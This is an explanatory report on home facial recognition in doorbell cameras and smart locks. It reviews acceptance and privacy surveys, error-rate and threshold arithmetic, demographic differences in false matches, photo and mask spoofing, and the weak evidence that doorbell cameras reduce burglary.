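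All the predictors significantly affected intention, and system quality stood out. Hizam and colleagues reached this ranking with both a statistical model like the one above and an artificial neural network. Researchers train the network to predict intention from people's scores, then vary one score at a time and check how much the predictions change. They usually report the result as "normalised importance", dividing each predictor's importance by that of the strongest one, so the strongest always gets 100%, however large or small its effect. For example, *Intention to Use SMS Vaccination Reminder and Management System among Health Centers* (2018), a Malaysian study, gives 100% for usefulness and 69% for attitude.

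Hizam and colleagues' abstract gives no coefficients and doesn't identify the country, so it is unclear whether system quality mattered much more than usefulness or only slightly more, and whose opinions the 475 answers represent. Statistical significance doesn't settle the first point, because it depends on sample size as well as effect size. With 475 people, even a simple correlation of about 0.09 is significant, and an effect that small would be of little practical interest.

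Still, quality would plausibly matter more at a front door than in an office program, because the owner of a face lock finds out at once when it fails. But the study measured people's beliefs about quality, and someone who has never owned such a lock can only guess how often it would fail.

The abstract does not list privacy concern or perceived risk among the predictors. The study is therefore good evidence that people consider more than usefulness and ease of use, but it does not show how they weigh usefulness against privacy.

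The role of social influence fits with other research on smart homes. *Do family factors affect the usage intention of smart homes?*, a Chinese study, found that perceived family support and trust were linked to a better attitude to smart homes through greater optimism. Perceived risk also altered how closely people's attitude to smart homes was linked to their intention to use one.

A survey of 303 Thai adults with some experience of smart home security devices covered products similar to face-recognising doorbells, but did not single out face recognition. Intention to use the devices was linked most strongly to a favourable attitude towards using them (coefficient 0.74), and less strongly to usefulness (0.25). But having a good opinion of using a device is nearly the same thing as intending to use it, so the 0.74 explains little. It is more informative that people who believed the systems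 were secure had a better attitude to them (0.26). Three quarters of the respondents were between 20 and 35.

### Approval in four countries

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, asked about approval instead of intention. In August and September 2019 they surveyed internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of face recognition. They mainly asked whether people accepted or opposed it in general, but also asked about private use, government use and different kinds of provider.

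| Country | Accept it in general | Accept private use | Accept private companies as providers | Odds ratio for reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 71% | 17% | 2.16 |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 50% | 20% | 2.10 |
| United States | 48% | 52% | 30% | 2.70 |
| Germany | 38% | 33% | 15% | 1.83 |

A home camera belongs in two of these columns. The household uses it privately, which about half of Americans accepted. But a private company supplies it and may store the face data, and only 30% of Americans accepted companies in that role. The gap was far wider in China. Kostka and colleagues conclude that people distinguish between using face recognition themselves and trusting a company to run it. The study did not ask about cameras that process data locally, which might seem to avoid this conflict.

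The last column compares people who considered face recognition more reliable than other ways of identifying someone with people who did not. If 40% of Americans in the second group accepted it (an invented figure), their odds of accepting it would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.70 gives odds of 1.8, or 64% acceptance, for the first group, assuming the groups are otherwise the same. The first group would then be 1.6 times as likely to accept it, not 2.7 times.

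Reliability was strongly linked to approval in all four countries, which agrees with Hizam and colleagues' result for system quality. The belief that face recognition improves security was similarly linked to approval, with odds ratios of 3.01 in Germany, 2.3 in the United States and 2.0 in the United Kingdom. For China the article gives 1.0, which would mean no difference, yet it describes the effect as significant there too, so one of the two must be a mistake.

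Unlike Liu and colleagues, Kostka and colleagues found that people who expected face recognition to violate privacy were significantly less likely to accept it. This held in each country, including China. The two Chinese results don't necessarily conflict. Kostka and colleagues surveyed people who knew of the technology, whether or not they used it, and their model had no separate measure of trust that could account for the effect of privacy. They also asked whether people accepted face recognition, and people can easily use it without accepting it, particularly if it is the quickest way into their building.

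Some caution is needed with the percentages. The survey company recruited people through mobile apps and websites, with small rewards such as vouchers. It did not reveal the topic in advance, which should have kept face recognition enthusiasts from volunteering in large numbers, but people who answer surveys inside apps may well like technology more than average. In China, some respondents may also have hesitated to criticise something the government promotes.

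Both models treat usefulness and privacy risk as separate quantities, but in home facial recognition they are hard to separate. Zhang, Pan and Lu study smart-home surveillance as a "personalization-privacy paradox", the idea that a service has to collect more about people in order to suit them better. A doorbell can announce Chris by name only because it stores Chris's face template, and storing the template also creates the privacy risk. An owner deciding whether to switch recognition on therefore has to take the two together, even though a researcher can statistically hold perceived risk constant and estimate the effect of more usefulness.

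### What people want in return

People can tick "agree" on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Offering them money for their data, or asking them to pay for protection, gives a better idea of how much they value privacy relative to other things.

In a Policygenius survey, 77% of insured Americans said no insurance discount would persuade them to install a doorbell camera that shares face recognition data, up from 67% a year earlier (Hurst and Sachon, 2022, *Most Americans still refuse to install data-sharing devices for insurance discounts*).

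The ten-point rise is probably real, but the estimates are less precise than a sample of 1,500 would normally give. Policygenius reports an average margin of error of 5.5 points for 2022 and 3.2 points for 2021. The margin for the difference between the two years is therefore about 6.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. A simple random sample of only about 320 people would have a margin of 5.5 points. Perhaps many of the 1,500 did not answer every question, or the weighting was heavy.

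The change may have had little to do with face recognition, because people seem to have become warier of trading personal data for insurance benefits in general. Over the same year, refusals also rose from 58% to 68% for apps that track driving and from 57% to 65% for smart home devices that share data with the insurer.

In 2022 the refusal rate was 12 percentage points higher for the face-recognising doorbell than for smart home devices in general. This gap may not be due to face recognition alone, because the doorbell question also mentioned sharing data with "third parties", while the other question was about the person's own insurer. Many people would object to unnamed third parties receiving any data from their home.

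The size of the discount also mattered. Of the 23% who would install the doorbell, about two thirds would do so only if their home insurance bill fell by at least half, leaving 7% or 8% of all respondents who might accept a smaller discount. Real discounts are much smaller than half. Hurst and Sachon give the example of the insurer Nationwide, whose customers saved an average of $50 a year with a kit that detects leaks and smoke alarms. *83% say “no way” to AI handling their home & auto insurance claims* (Howard and Swartz, 2021) found that the share who refused was virtually the same in every age group, so young people's familiarity with the technology did not make them more likely to accept.

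The survey asked about one trade-off at a time. Choice experiments let researchers put a price on individual features. In conjoint analysis, a common form described in *Security Update Labels* (2019), people see several invented products with different features and prices, choose the one they would buy or refuse them all, and then repeat the exercise with new products. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. In that study, a guarantee of security updates strongly affected which product people chose.

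When price is one of the features, the weights can be converted into money:

willingness to pay = weight of the feature / weight of one dollar

Suppose storing face data only on the camera adds 0.6 to a product's appeal, and each extra dollar in price subtracts 0.02. Buyers would then pay about 0.6 / 0.02 = $30 more for local storage. These numbers are invented, but an experiment could measure the real ones.

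Researchers have used similar designs for other kinds of data and devices. In *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms*, Prince and Wallsten used choice surveys in six countries, including the United States, Brazil and Germany, to estimate how much people value the privacy of biometric data and several other kinds of online information. The experiment in *Which privacy and security attributes most impact consumers' risk perception* showed people an imaginary device with one privacy or security fact on its label, and measured both how risky the device seemed and how willing they were to buy it. It helps to measure these separately because a fact can alarm people without stopping them from buying.

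The purchases in these designs are imaginary, and people tend to be more generous with money they don't have to spend. Ul Haque and Khan reduced this problem with a lottery, which gave 265 American participants a reason to choose what they wanted. Participants chose between additional privacy controls and $9.99, $19.99 or $29.99 in cash, with some considering a camera and others a light bulb. Both the riskiness of the device and the amount of cash influenced their choices.

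This result is in tension with the 77% who told Policygenius that no discount would be enough. In the lottery, sums of $30 or less made a measurable difference. The two bargains were different, since the lottery did not involve sending face data to third parties. But survey respondents can also express disapproval by refusing a discount without giving up any money, and some of the 77% might reconsider if an insurer offered them a specific amount.

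### From intention to behaviour

Car insurance allows a rough check on this, because insurers have long offered discounts for using apps that track driving. In the 2021 Policygenius survey, 43% of drivers said they would use such an app for a discount, but 74% of those wanted their rates to fall by more than half. That leaves about 11% of all drivers who would accept a smaller discount. Policygenius puts the average saving at only 20%, yet a J.D. Power survey from the same year, cited by Hurst and Sachon, found that 16% of car insurance customers had opted in.

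More people had accepted an ordinary discount than the survey answers suggested. The two surveys had different samples, which could explain the five-point gap. But the 16% is a share of all customers, some of whom had presumably never received an offer, so the rate among those who did was probably higher. If people behave the same way with doorbells, surveys overstate how many would refuse to share face data. Driving data may be a poor guide, however, because it describes the customer who agreed to share it, while a doorbell's data is mostly about other people.

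Intention can also change after people have bought a device and learned what it does. Khatun and colleagues studied this with two groups of smart home users. In the first, 35 people ran software called IoT Inspector on their home networks. It listed how often each device sent data, and to which internet domain and country. In the second, 132 people saw simulated reports with varying amounts of advertising-related traffic.

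In both groups, people were more satisfied when a device handled data as they had expected, and satisfied people were more inclined to keep using it. In people's own homes, satisfied people were also more willing to block some of the device's traffic, but in the experiment this willingness depended mainly on concern about data collection. A person may therefore intend to keep a camera but want to block some of the data it sends. Under the technology acceptance model, which has a single measure of intention, this person would count simply as an accepting user.

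Participants marked the traffic they would be willing to block, but the researchers did not measure whether they went on to block any of it. The 35 participants in the field study had also signed up to use a network monitoring tool, which people indifferent to privacy do not usually do.

These methods all depend on people understanding what they are being asked about, and many do not. *Do They Understand What They Are Using?* (2024) cites a survey in which 90% of participants were familiar with face recognition but only 5% felt they knew enough to form a solid opinion about it. In Kostka and colleagues' survey, a fifth of German respondents reported seeing face recognition in streets and railway stations, although only one station in the country had tried it, so they had probably seen ordinary cameras. People who cannot tell the two apart in a station are unlikely to know whether a neighbour's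 doorbell uses face recognition.

None of the acceptance models accounts for bystanders such as couriers, and neither does the privacy calculus, which assumes that the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit and can decline the trade. At a front door, the owner gets the alert, but the system adds the courier's face to its library, and the courier can avoid this only by refusing the delivery. An owner can weigh the benefits and risks sensibly and decide to switch recognition on without considering the risk to the courier.

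## How accurate recognition is at a front door and what it adds to security

How often facial recognition at a front door names the right people depends on the match threshold, the number of people enrolled and the number of strangers who come to the door. Ring warns on its help page that misidentification can occur but gives no error rate. An owner can still estimate how often errors will happen by assuming plausible rates.

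### The match threshold and the cost of each error

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large public tests of face recognition software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that do not. Better software can lower both rates, but changing the similarity threshold for a match lowers one and raises the other.

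A similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.78 against Chris's stored template does not mean there is a 78% chance that the visitor is Chris. Developers also use different scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. The only way to find out how many errors a threshold produces is to test it on many faces.

A wrong doorbell alert usually does far less harm than a wrongly opened lock, because the owner can check the video. A recognition error is more serious if the owner has turned off alerts for familiar people, because a stranger mistaken for one of them triggers no alert. Ring therefore advises owners to keep alerts on for everyone, though many people presumably want recognition so that they stop getting alerts about their own family.

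### How often a stranger gets a name

Let m be the false match rate for one comparison, and N the number of enrolled people. The chance that a stranger does not match one particular enrolled person is 1 − m. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the stranger matches none of them is (1 − m)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

P = 1 − (1 − m)^N

Suppose that m is 1 in 10,000 and that the household has named 50 people, the most a Ring library holds. Then

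P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

With 40 strangers a day, the camera would give a wrong name about once every five days. When the chance of a false match with any one enrolled person is this small, the chance of a wrong name is almost exactly proportional to the number of people enrolled, so a household with ten enrolled people would see a wrong name about once every 25 days.

Now add ten visits a day by enrolled people, and suppose the software recognises them 95% of the time. That gives 9.5 correct names a day. Leaving aside cases where it confuses two enrolled people, the share of named alerts that are right is

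9.5 / (9.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.98, or 98%

The share of named alerts that are right depends on who comes to the door as well as on the software, so two neighbours with identical doorbells could reasonably disagree about how well recognition works. If enrolled people came only once a day, the same camera would give an average of 0.95 correct names and 0.2 wrong ones a day, and only 83% of its named alerts would be right.

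The table shows what happens when the maker moves the threshold, again with 50 enrolled people, 40 strangers and ten enrolled visits a day. The rates in the first three columns are assumed.

| Threshold | False match rate per comparison | Enrolled visits recognised | Wrong names | Enrolled visits missed | Named alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 in 1,000 | 98% | About 2 a day | 1 every 5 days | 83% |
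| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1 every 5 days | 1 every 2 days | 98% |
| Strict | 1 in 1,000,000 | 85% | 1 every 500 days | 3 every 2 days | Over 99.9% |

Moving from the medium to the strict threshold prevents about one wrong name every five days but causes one more missed name every day. The change is worthwhile only if the owner minds a wrong name at least five times as much as a missed one. Many owners would not, since both mistakes take a few seconds to sort out.

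Real errors would be less evenly spread than these averages suggest, because the 40 strangers each day include neighbours and couriers who keep coming back. Someone whose face resembles an enrolled person's will probably trigger the same false match repeatedly. One household might go a year without a false match, while another gets one every morning from the same postman.

The comparisons are not fully independent either. A stranger who looks like one of two enrolled sisters is more likely than average to look like the other. NIST also cautions that some search software doesn't make N separate comparisons. It may adjust each score based on the others, or search an index instead of the whole library. With some products, the false alarm rate hardly rises as the library grows. Indexes mainly speed up searches of very large databases, so a home system with 50 faces probably has little need for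 one.

### The same sum for a lock

For a lock with five enrolled residents and the same false match rate of 1 in 10,000,

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5 ≈ 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If the lock scanned 40 strangers a day, it would open to one of them about every 50 days. But a face lock scans far fewer people than a doorbell camera, because it reads faces only from about a metre away. With four strangers a day, it would open to a stranger about once every 500 days. That may still be too often for a front door, although the stranger would usually be a courier who wasn't trying to get in.

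With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the lock would open wrongly about once every 137 years. If this stricter threshold cut recognition of residents from 95% to 85%, and they unlocked the door ten times a day, they would have one more failed attempt daily. For the lock, the stricter threshold is worthwhile if a wrong opening is at least 500 times as bad as a failed attempt. Most people would surely think it is, since a failed attempt takes a few seconds and a wrong opening could lead to the loss of everything in the house.

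Even at the medium threshold, a burglar would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being mistaken for a resident, so breaking a window would be more reliable. The people most likely to get past a face lock are relatives who look like a resident, especially an identical twin, and anyone who holds up a convincing copy of the resident's face.

### Test photographs and doorstep video

The best software does much better than the rates assumed above. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's software missed 1.08% of true matches in a NIST test that compares pairs of photographs taken at border crossings, with the false match rate set at 1 in 1,000,000. It ranked only 112th among more than 350 algorithms. In a separate test that searches a large database for each face, NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database,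 according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

A doorbell with Iris ID's error rates would give a wrong name about once every 500 days and recognise enrolled people 99% of the time, but those rates come from photographs unlike any a doorbell records. Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition software, lists visa photographs, mugshots, border crossings and kiosks among the image sources in NIST's one-to-one tests. NIST says the visa-style photographs are taken by an attendant with a dedicated camera, with good exposure, a uniform pose and no glasses. When IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in August 2026, it called NIST's database search test "operationally relevant". That is a fair description for a company that sells to governments, but the test is less relevant to a doorbell camera at night.

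Ring says its 1080p cameras recognise faces from around 2 metres, and its sharper 2K and 4K cameras from up to 3 or 4 metres. Masks, sunglasses and helmets can hide too much of the face. Recognition is also worse in low light or strong contrast, and when people move quickly or walk across the view instead of towards the lens. Ring recommends mounting a doorbell about 1.2 metres above the ground, because a higher camera recognises people only when they come closer.

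Most visitors stand still at the door while they wait for someone to answer, which gives the camera longer to get a clear view than the second and a half or so it takes to walk 2 metres at normal pace. The short range also limits which bystanders the system can recognise. A 1080p doorbell would seldom recognise anyone on the pavement if the door is set well back from the street, but it easily could if the door opens directly onto the pavement.

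Poor images should produce more missed names than wrong ones. NIST states that they raise the rate of false negatives, while their effect on false positives varies between algorithms and needs more study. It also reports that leading algorithms are getting better at handling poor images. Video helps too, because a camera records many frames of each visit and the software needs only one or two good ones. The assumed 95% might therefore be too low for a caller who faces the lens in daylight and far too high for a teenager in a hood running past at dusk.

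Deployed systems can still produce many false matches. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system, according to the Federal Trade Commission, "generated thousands of false-positive matches". A shop that scans customers for suspected offenders differs from a home in how many faces it compares and how people respond to a match. But the case shows that good laboratory results for the best software don't guarantee that a particular installation will be accurate.

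An independent test of home products would need to have the same people approach each camera in daylight, in darkness and with their faces partly covered, then count false matches and missed matches. Consumer Reports tests home cameras, but its article on face recognition gives no error rates. The article reports that none of its 10 top-rated cameras had face recognition, so a camera can evidently do its main job well without it.

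Owners have to correct some errors themselves. Ring lets them merge two profiles of the same person, and remove photographs of somebody else from a profile by tapping "This is not [Name]". If an owner never removes those photographs, recognition may get worse over time, because a profile with photographs of two people is a poor basis for recognising either.

Such errors would plausibly reduce an owner's trust, but the acceptance surveys are only indirect evidence of this. Hizam and colleagues linked intention to use face recognition at home with perceived system quality, and Kostka and colleagues linked approval with perceived reliability. Both measured beliefs at one point in time. Researchers would have to follow owners over time and compare those who got wrong alerts with those who didn't to find out how mistakes affect trust. Repeated errors about the same neighbour might reduce trust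 more than scattered ones, or owners might learn to ignore them.

### Whose faces the software confuses

A single false match rate hides large differences between groups of people. NIST compared men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, using country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. When the women searched for were not in the database, one algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

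Part of the 200-fold gap came from the database itself, which held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. The software confuses people mostly with others from the same group, so an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. Correcting for this gives

200 × 27,994 / 94,115 ≈ 60

A 60-fold difference per comparison is still very large, and it is the better figure for a home, where the library of faces is small and may hold only one family.

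NIST also charts false match rates for one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, at a threshold meant to give a rate of about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The photos were good-quality portraits, so bad lighting can't explain the difference. NIST attributes the difference to developers neither training such software on sufficiently diverse faces nor training it to equalise the error rates.

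If a lock used that software at that threshold, and its only enrolled resident was a Nigerian woman over 65, it would open to about one in 72 women of similar age and origin. A young Polish man's lock would open to one in 16,000 men like him. Nothing suggests that a home lock uses this algorithm or threshold, but the example shows who would bear the risk. A false match in a shop's search for suspected thieves harms the innocent customer, whereas a false match by a face lock leaves the resident with a less secure door and no way of knowing it.

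In NIST's tests, false matches were generally more common among African and Asian faces, women, old people and the very young, though with exceptions. The age effect could matter particularly at home, since children bring home friends of their own age. Differences in false non-matches are much smaller, but the camera can add to them. It may underexpose skin that reflects less light, and it may catch tall people at an awkward angle, which seems likely with a doorbell at waist or chest height.

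Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019, but the difference can still be threefold or 200-fold depending on the software. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate, which makes the system stricter for everyone. A household can't do this if the maker controls the threshold. Ring says it tests its models across gender, ethnicity, age and differences in appearance, but its help page gives no results by group, so an owner can't tell whether the software is closer to the best case or the worst.

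### Photographs and masks

A low false match rate does not protect against a photograph of a resident, because the software is designed to give a high score to two images of the same face, and a good print is such an image. Better matching may even make the lock more likely to accept the photograph. The lock therefore needs a separate check, often called liveness detection, that a real person is standing in front of it.

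The simplest attack uses a printed photo, which a depth sensor like the one in SwitchBot's lock can reject because paper is flat. A video on a phone screen could defeat a check that looks only for blinking and movement, but the screen is also flat. A mask shaped like the resident's face has depth, so the lock would have to detect something else, such as the way skin reflects infrared light. But making a good mask takes far more work than printing a photo from social media.

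These attacks are more plausible from someone who wants to enter one particular home than from a burglar choosing between houses. A former partner, for example, may have hundreds of photographs of the resident and know when the house is empty. A stricter liveness check, like a stricter match threshold, will turn away more real residents, perhaps because of sunglasses or bright sunlight on the sensor.

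A doorbell that only sends alerts needs this protection less. Someone holding up a picture of Chris might trigger a "Chris at Front Door" alert, but would still be outside. The risk is greater if the owner then opens the door remotely without looking at the video.

### What a name adds to security

A home camera cannot name an unknown burglar, but Consumer Reports points out that its video may help the police, who can run it through their own face recognition system. But they can do that with footage from any sufficiently sharp camera, whether or not the owner has paid for recognition.

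The system could make the household safer indirectly by separating strangers from familiar people, so that the owner pays attention to the right alerts. With the medium threshold, the doorbell in the example would correctly name 9.5 of its 50 daily visitors. An owner who silenced those alerts would still get about 40 a day. Recognition would help more at a quiet house where most of the movement is the family's own.

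An alert about a stranger is also poor evidence of danger. If a burglar comes to this house once in ten years, the camera records about 146,000 visits by strangers in that time (40 a day for 3,650 days), and all but one are harmless. A burglar who covers their face would not count as a new face, and would set off the same "Person" alert as a courier in a helmet.

Ring's alerts can also miss a second visitor. When the camera recognises a familiar person whose alerts are on, the owner gets one alert with that person's name and no second alert if someone else appears a few seconds later. If someone follows a child to the door, the phone may therefore show only the child's name, and the owner has to open the recording to see the other person.

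Recognition is most useful for security when the owner already knows who poses the threat. Consumer Reports gives the example of an owner who fears that an ex may be stalking them. An alert with that person's name could give the owner time to lock the door or call for help. A false non-match is the more dangerous error in this case, so this owner would want a looser threshold than someone who mainly wants to know when the children are home, and a product with one fixed threshold can't suit both.

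### Doorbell cameras and burglary

The evidence that doorbell cameras prevent burglary is weak, apart from any question of what face recognition adds. Ring's best-known claim is that burglaries fell by 55% in Wilshire Park, Los Angeles, compared with surrounding neighbourhoods, after it installed around 40 doorbells there in 2015, on about 10% of the homes. Amazon cited the figure when it bought Ring, and more than a dozen small cities committed public money to doorbell discounts.

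In *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018), MIT Technology Review could not reproduce the result. The Los Angeles police had calculated a 42% reduction over a different period, but half of that reduction came from adjusting for a rise in burglary nearby. Public crime data show that burglaries rose in both periods in the three districts where Ring had placed its doorbells. Ring would not share its data or method. Its later trial in Newark, New Jersey, was also weak evidence that the doorbells reduce burglary. Ring said burglaries fell by more than 50% in the trial areas, but they fell by up to 65% in other parts of the city.

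West Valley City in Utah ran its own comparison from September 2017 to August 2018. It distributed doorbells to about 10% of households in an area of 764 homes and used a neighbouring area of 754 homes as a control. Burglaries fell by 41% in the area with the doorbells and by 50% in the control area.

This doesn't show that doorbells attract burglars. If each area had started with 20 burglaries a year (an invented figure), the gap between 41% and 50% would be about two burglaries. Ring also offered discounts in both areas, so some homes in the control group may have bought a doorbell. In Los Angeles, residents chose whether to take a doorbell. Maria Cuellar, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the magazine that volunteers may differ from their neighbours, for example by being more afraid of crime or already having other security measures. Assigning the doorbells at random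 would solve this problem.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of the Safer Streets Fund round 2, year ending March 2022* (2024) was much larger and used a better method, but it studied many measures at once. The research company Verian assessed crime prevention projects in 50 areas of England and Wales, comparing each area with a weighted mix of unfunded areas that had similar crime trends. In the areas that targeted burglary, police recorded 525 burglaries between April and June 2022, against 541 expected without the programme. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 89 fewer burglaries to 57 more.

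Only nine of the 50 areas installed video doorbells, usually alongside other measures such as street cameras, lighting or better locks. If doorbells had cut burglary by a fifth in those nine areas, and burglaries were spread evenly over all 50, the total would have fallen by about 20 burglaries, too few to distinguish from chance in this evaluation. Privacy rules also reduced the number of doorbells. One area gave them only to homes where the camera would film private space, and spent the money it saved on street cameras.

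The Home Office's *Evaluation of the Safer Streets Fund Round 1, year ending March 2021* (2023) found no significant early effect on burglary either from the programme's first round, which included doorbells among its home security measures. A follow-up covering 12 months also found no significant effect on recorded crime. But the first round did lead to a nine-percentage-point fall in the share of residents worried about being mugged or robbed. In the second round, local teams reported that doorbells made people feel safer. Feeling safer is not evidence of fewer burglaries, but it has some value in itself and may explain part of the cameras' popularity.

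Other American evidence is more indirect. Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?* describes an MIT Media Lab study that found no significant correlation in Los Angeles between crime rates and how often people posted on Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing videos and warnings. Posting is a poor measure of how many homes have a camera, so this is weak evidence about deterrence. Akron, Ohio, gave away 454 Ring doorbells in about four months, after which police reported that none had directly helped detectives with a specific case. Washington, DC, has had more success with its subsidised cameras. The *PSCIP FY24 Annual Report* from OVSJG, the city office that runs the programme, lists cases in which police used the footage, including four murder cases in which they made arrests. The office says it can't measure how many crimes the cameras deterred.

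In a survey of burglars described by Consumers' Checkbook, about half said they would abandon a break-in if they noticed a security system or camera. Even if they are telling the truth, they are deterred by a camera they can see. They can't see whether the owner has switched on face recognition, so the feature can add little deterrence unless burglars come to expect it everywhere.

A 40-year review of public closed-circuit television, described by Scientific American, linked actively monitored systems with a significant reduction in crime, but not passively monitored ones. Most home cameras are closer to the passive kind, since their owners check them only after an alert. Recognition could bring them slightly closer to active monitoring if it made owners respond faster to strangers. However, according to Popular Science's *The Opt Out*, the studies it reviewed did not specifically test cameras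 that residents monitor themselves.

None of these trials isolates the effect of face recognition. The Ring trials took place years before the company introduced Familiar Faces in 2025, and the British evaluation did not examine recognition. A proper test would give every participating home the same camera and switch recognition on in a randomly chosen half.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 1% of homes with a camera are burgled each year and that recognition lowers this to 0.9%. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 150,000 homes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if recognition cut burglary in half, they would need about 4,700 per group. They could learn more from a smaller trial if they measured things that happen every day, such as how quickly owners look at an alert about a stranger and how often they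 ignore one.

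## When people find face recognition intrusive

Even a camera that never makes a mistake can seem intrusive. Chris might be pleased that a friend's doorbell announces "Chris at Front Door", but object if the camera's maker kept the face template or if the police obtained a list of Chris's visits. The face and the camera are the same in each case, so the objection must come from something else, such as who holds the data.

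According to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whether people find something intrusive depends on where their information goes and on what terms. Each setting, such as a clinic, an office or a home, has norms about who may learn what, and people object when information is shared in a way that breaks those norms. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient who willingly shows medical records to a doctor in confidence but might not want a boss to see them.

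### One doorstep scan in five parts

The theory describes every data flow by the same five parts.

| Part | What it means | When a doorbell scans a courier |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The person or device that passes the information on | The doorbell |
| Subject | The person whom the information describes | The courier |
| Recipient | Whoever gets the information | The householder |
| Type of data | What the information consists of | A face template and the time of the visit |
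| Condition of transfer | The terms on which the information moves, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle | The householder wants to know who is at the door, and nobody asks the courier |

A change in any part of an information flow can break a privacy norm. Few couriers would mind a householder looking out of the window to see who is knocking. A doorbell with face recognition gives the same householder information about the same courier, but the type of data is different, because a face template lets software recognise the courier next month. The condition is also different, because a householder soon forgets most callers, while the system may keep them on file.

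A face scan may seem more or less intrusive depending on who receives the data, even if nothing else changes. By custom, a householder has a reason to know who is at the door, but a camera company has no such reason to know which doors a courier visits. Ring's cloud system sends face data to Amazon before the householder's phone receives a name. One scan therefore sends information to both the company and the householder, and a courier could accept one of these flows and reject the other.

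Whether people accept sharing this information with the police depends largely on when the police can get it. The police may have a good reason to learn who came to a house on the night of a burglary. Many people who accept sharing in that case would presumably reject letting the police look up every visitor at any time, including those making social visits.

Contextual integrity suits home cameras better than the privacy calculus in one respect. It allows the person recorded to be someone other than the camera's owner, so it can account for bystanders.

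However, researchers have to ask people what the norms are, and a new technology may not have settled norms yet. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, caution that norms vary between cultures and may change over time. Breaking a norm also isn't always wrong. Nissenbaum would judge a new flow of information by whether it serves the purposes of its setting, and a doorbell that announces callers to a blind resident arguably does.

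### How Americans judged smart-home data flows

Apthorpe and colleagues used the theory to design a survey. They combined eight smart home devices, including a security camera and a door lock, with nine types of data, eight recipients and a list of conditions. After they removed combinations that made no sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, 3,840 data flows remained. They recruited 2,000 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 1,731 who passed an attention check. Each person rated flows from one device on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable).

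Most average acceptability scores were below zero. The owner's consent made the biggest difference, with averages between 0.58 and 1.38 depending on the recipient. For the manufacturer and the police, no condition except consent, notice or an emergency brought the average above zero. Only indefinite storage and use for advertising scored lower than sharing with no condition. Sharing was least acceptable when the data came from security cameras, door locks and refrigerators.

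These results fit the theory, but they are a poor guide to doorbells. The averages for each condition cover all eight devices, and none of the flows involved face recognition. More importantly, the subject was always the device's owner, so consent meant the owner's consent, which can't substitute for a courier's. Apthorpe and colleagues suggested guests as a subject for later surveys.

*User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 11 American smart home owners that help explain why it matters so much who receives the data. The owners judged each recipient by what they got in return. They worried least about manufacturers, which supplied updates and new features, and trusted them without checking how they used the data. They worried a good deal about internet providers, which seemed to offer nothing in return. A courier gets no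 updates from Amazon, so might view it much as these owners viewed their internet providers.

### Comfort with face recognition in 35 situations

Seng, Al-Ameen and Wright (2021) asked about face recognition directly in *A First Look into Users' Perceptions of Facial Recognition*. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk in June and July 2019 and kept the answers of the 314 who passed all the attention checks. Participants read an illustrated tutorial on the technology, then each read 14 short scenarios drawn at random from a set of 35. They rated from 1 to 7 how useful face recognition would be in each scenario and how comfortable they would feel. They also explained their ratings in their own words.

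The scenarios covered eight contexts. The table shows the range of average comfort scores in each, listed separately for people who believed they had encountered the scenario in real life and those who did not.

| Context | Scenarios | Comfort, not encountered | Comfort, encountered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone or laptop | 4 | 4.2–4.8 | 4.5–6.5 |
| Unlocking the door at home | 2 | 4.0–4.2 | 3.7–4.6 |
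| Payments and cash machines | 7 | 2.8–4.4 | 4.7–5.6 |
| Identification at a service desk or store pickup | 6 | 3.2–4.3 | 3.9–5.6 |
| Personalised service and advertising | 8 | 2.3–3.5 | 3.3–5.6 |
| Tracking people in shops or at public events | 5 | 1.7–3.2 | 3.3–4.8 |
| Boarding a flight | 2 | 4.3–4.4 | 4.9–5.2 |
| Recording class attendance | 1 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The only home use the study covered was a face lock. In one scenario the face replaced the key, and in the other the lock required both. Comfort averaged about 4.1 in both, almost exactly the middle of the scale. People who had never encountered such a lock rated its usefulness at 4.8, higher than their comfort with it. Requiring a key as well made no significant difference to either rating. The low score of 3.7 in the table comes from the few people, probably fewer than 15, who believed they had used a lock that needed both a face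 and a key.

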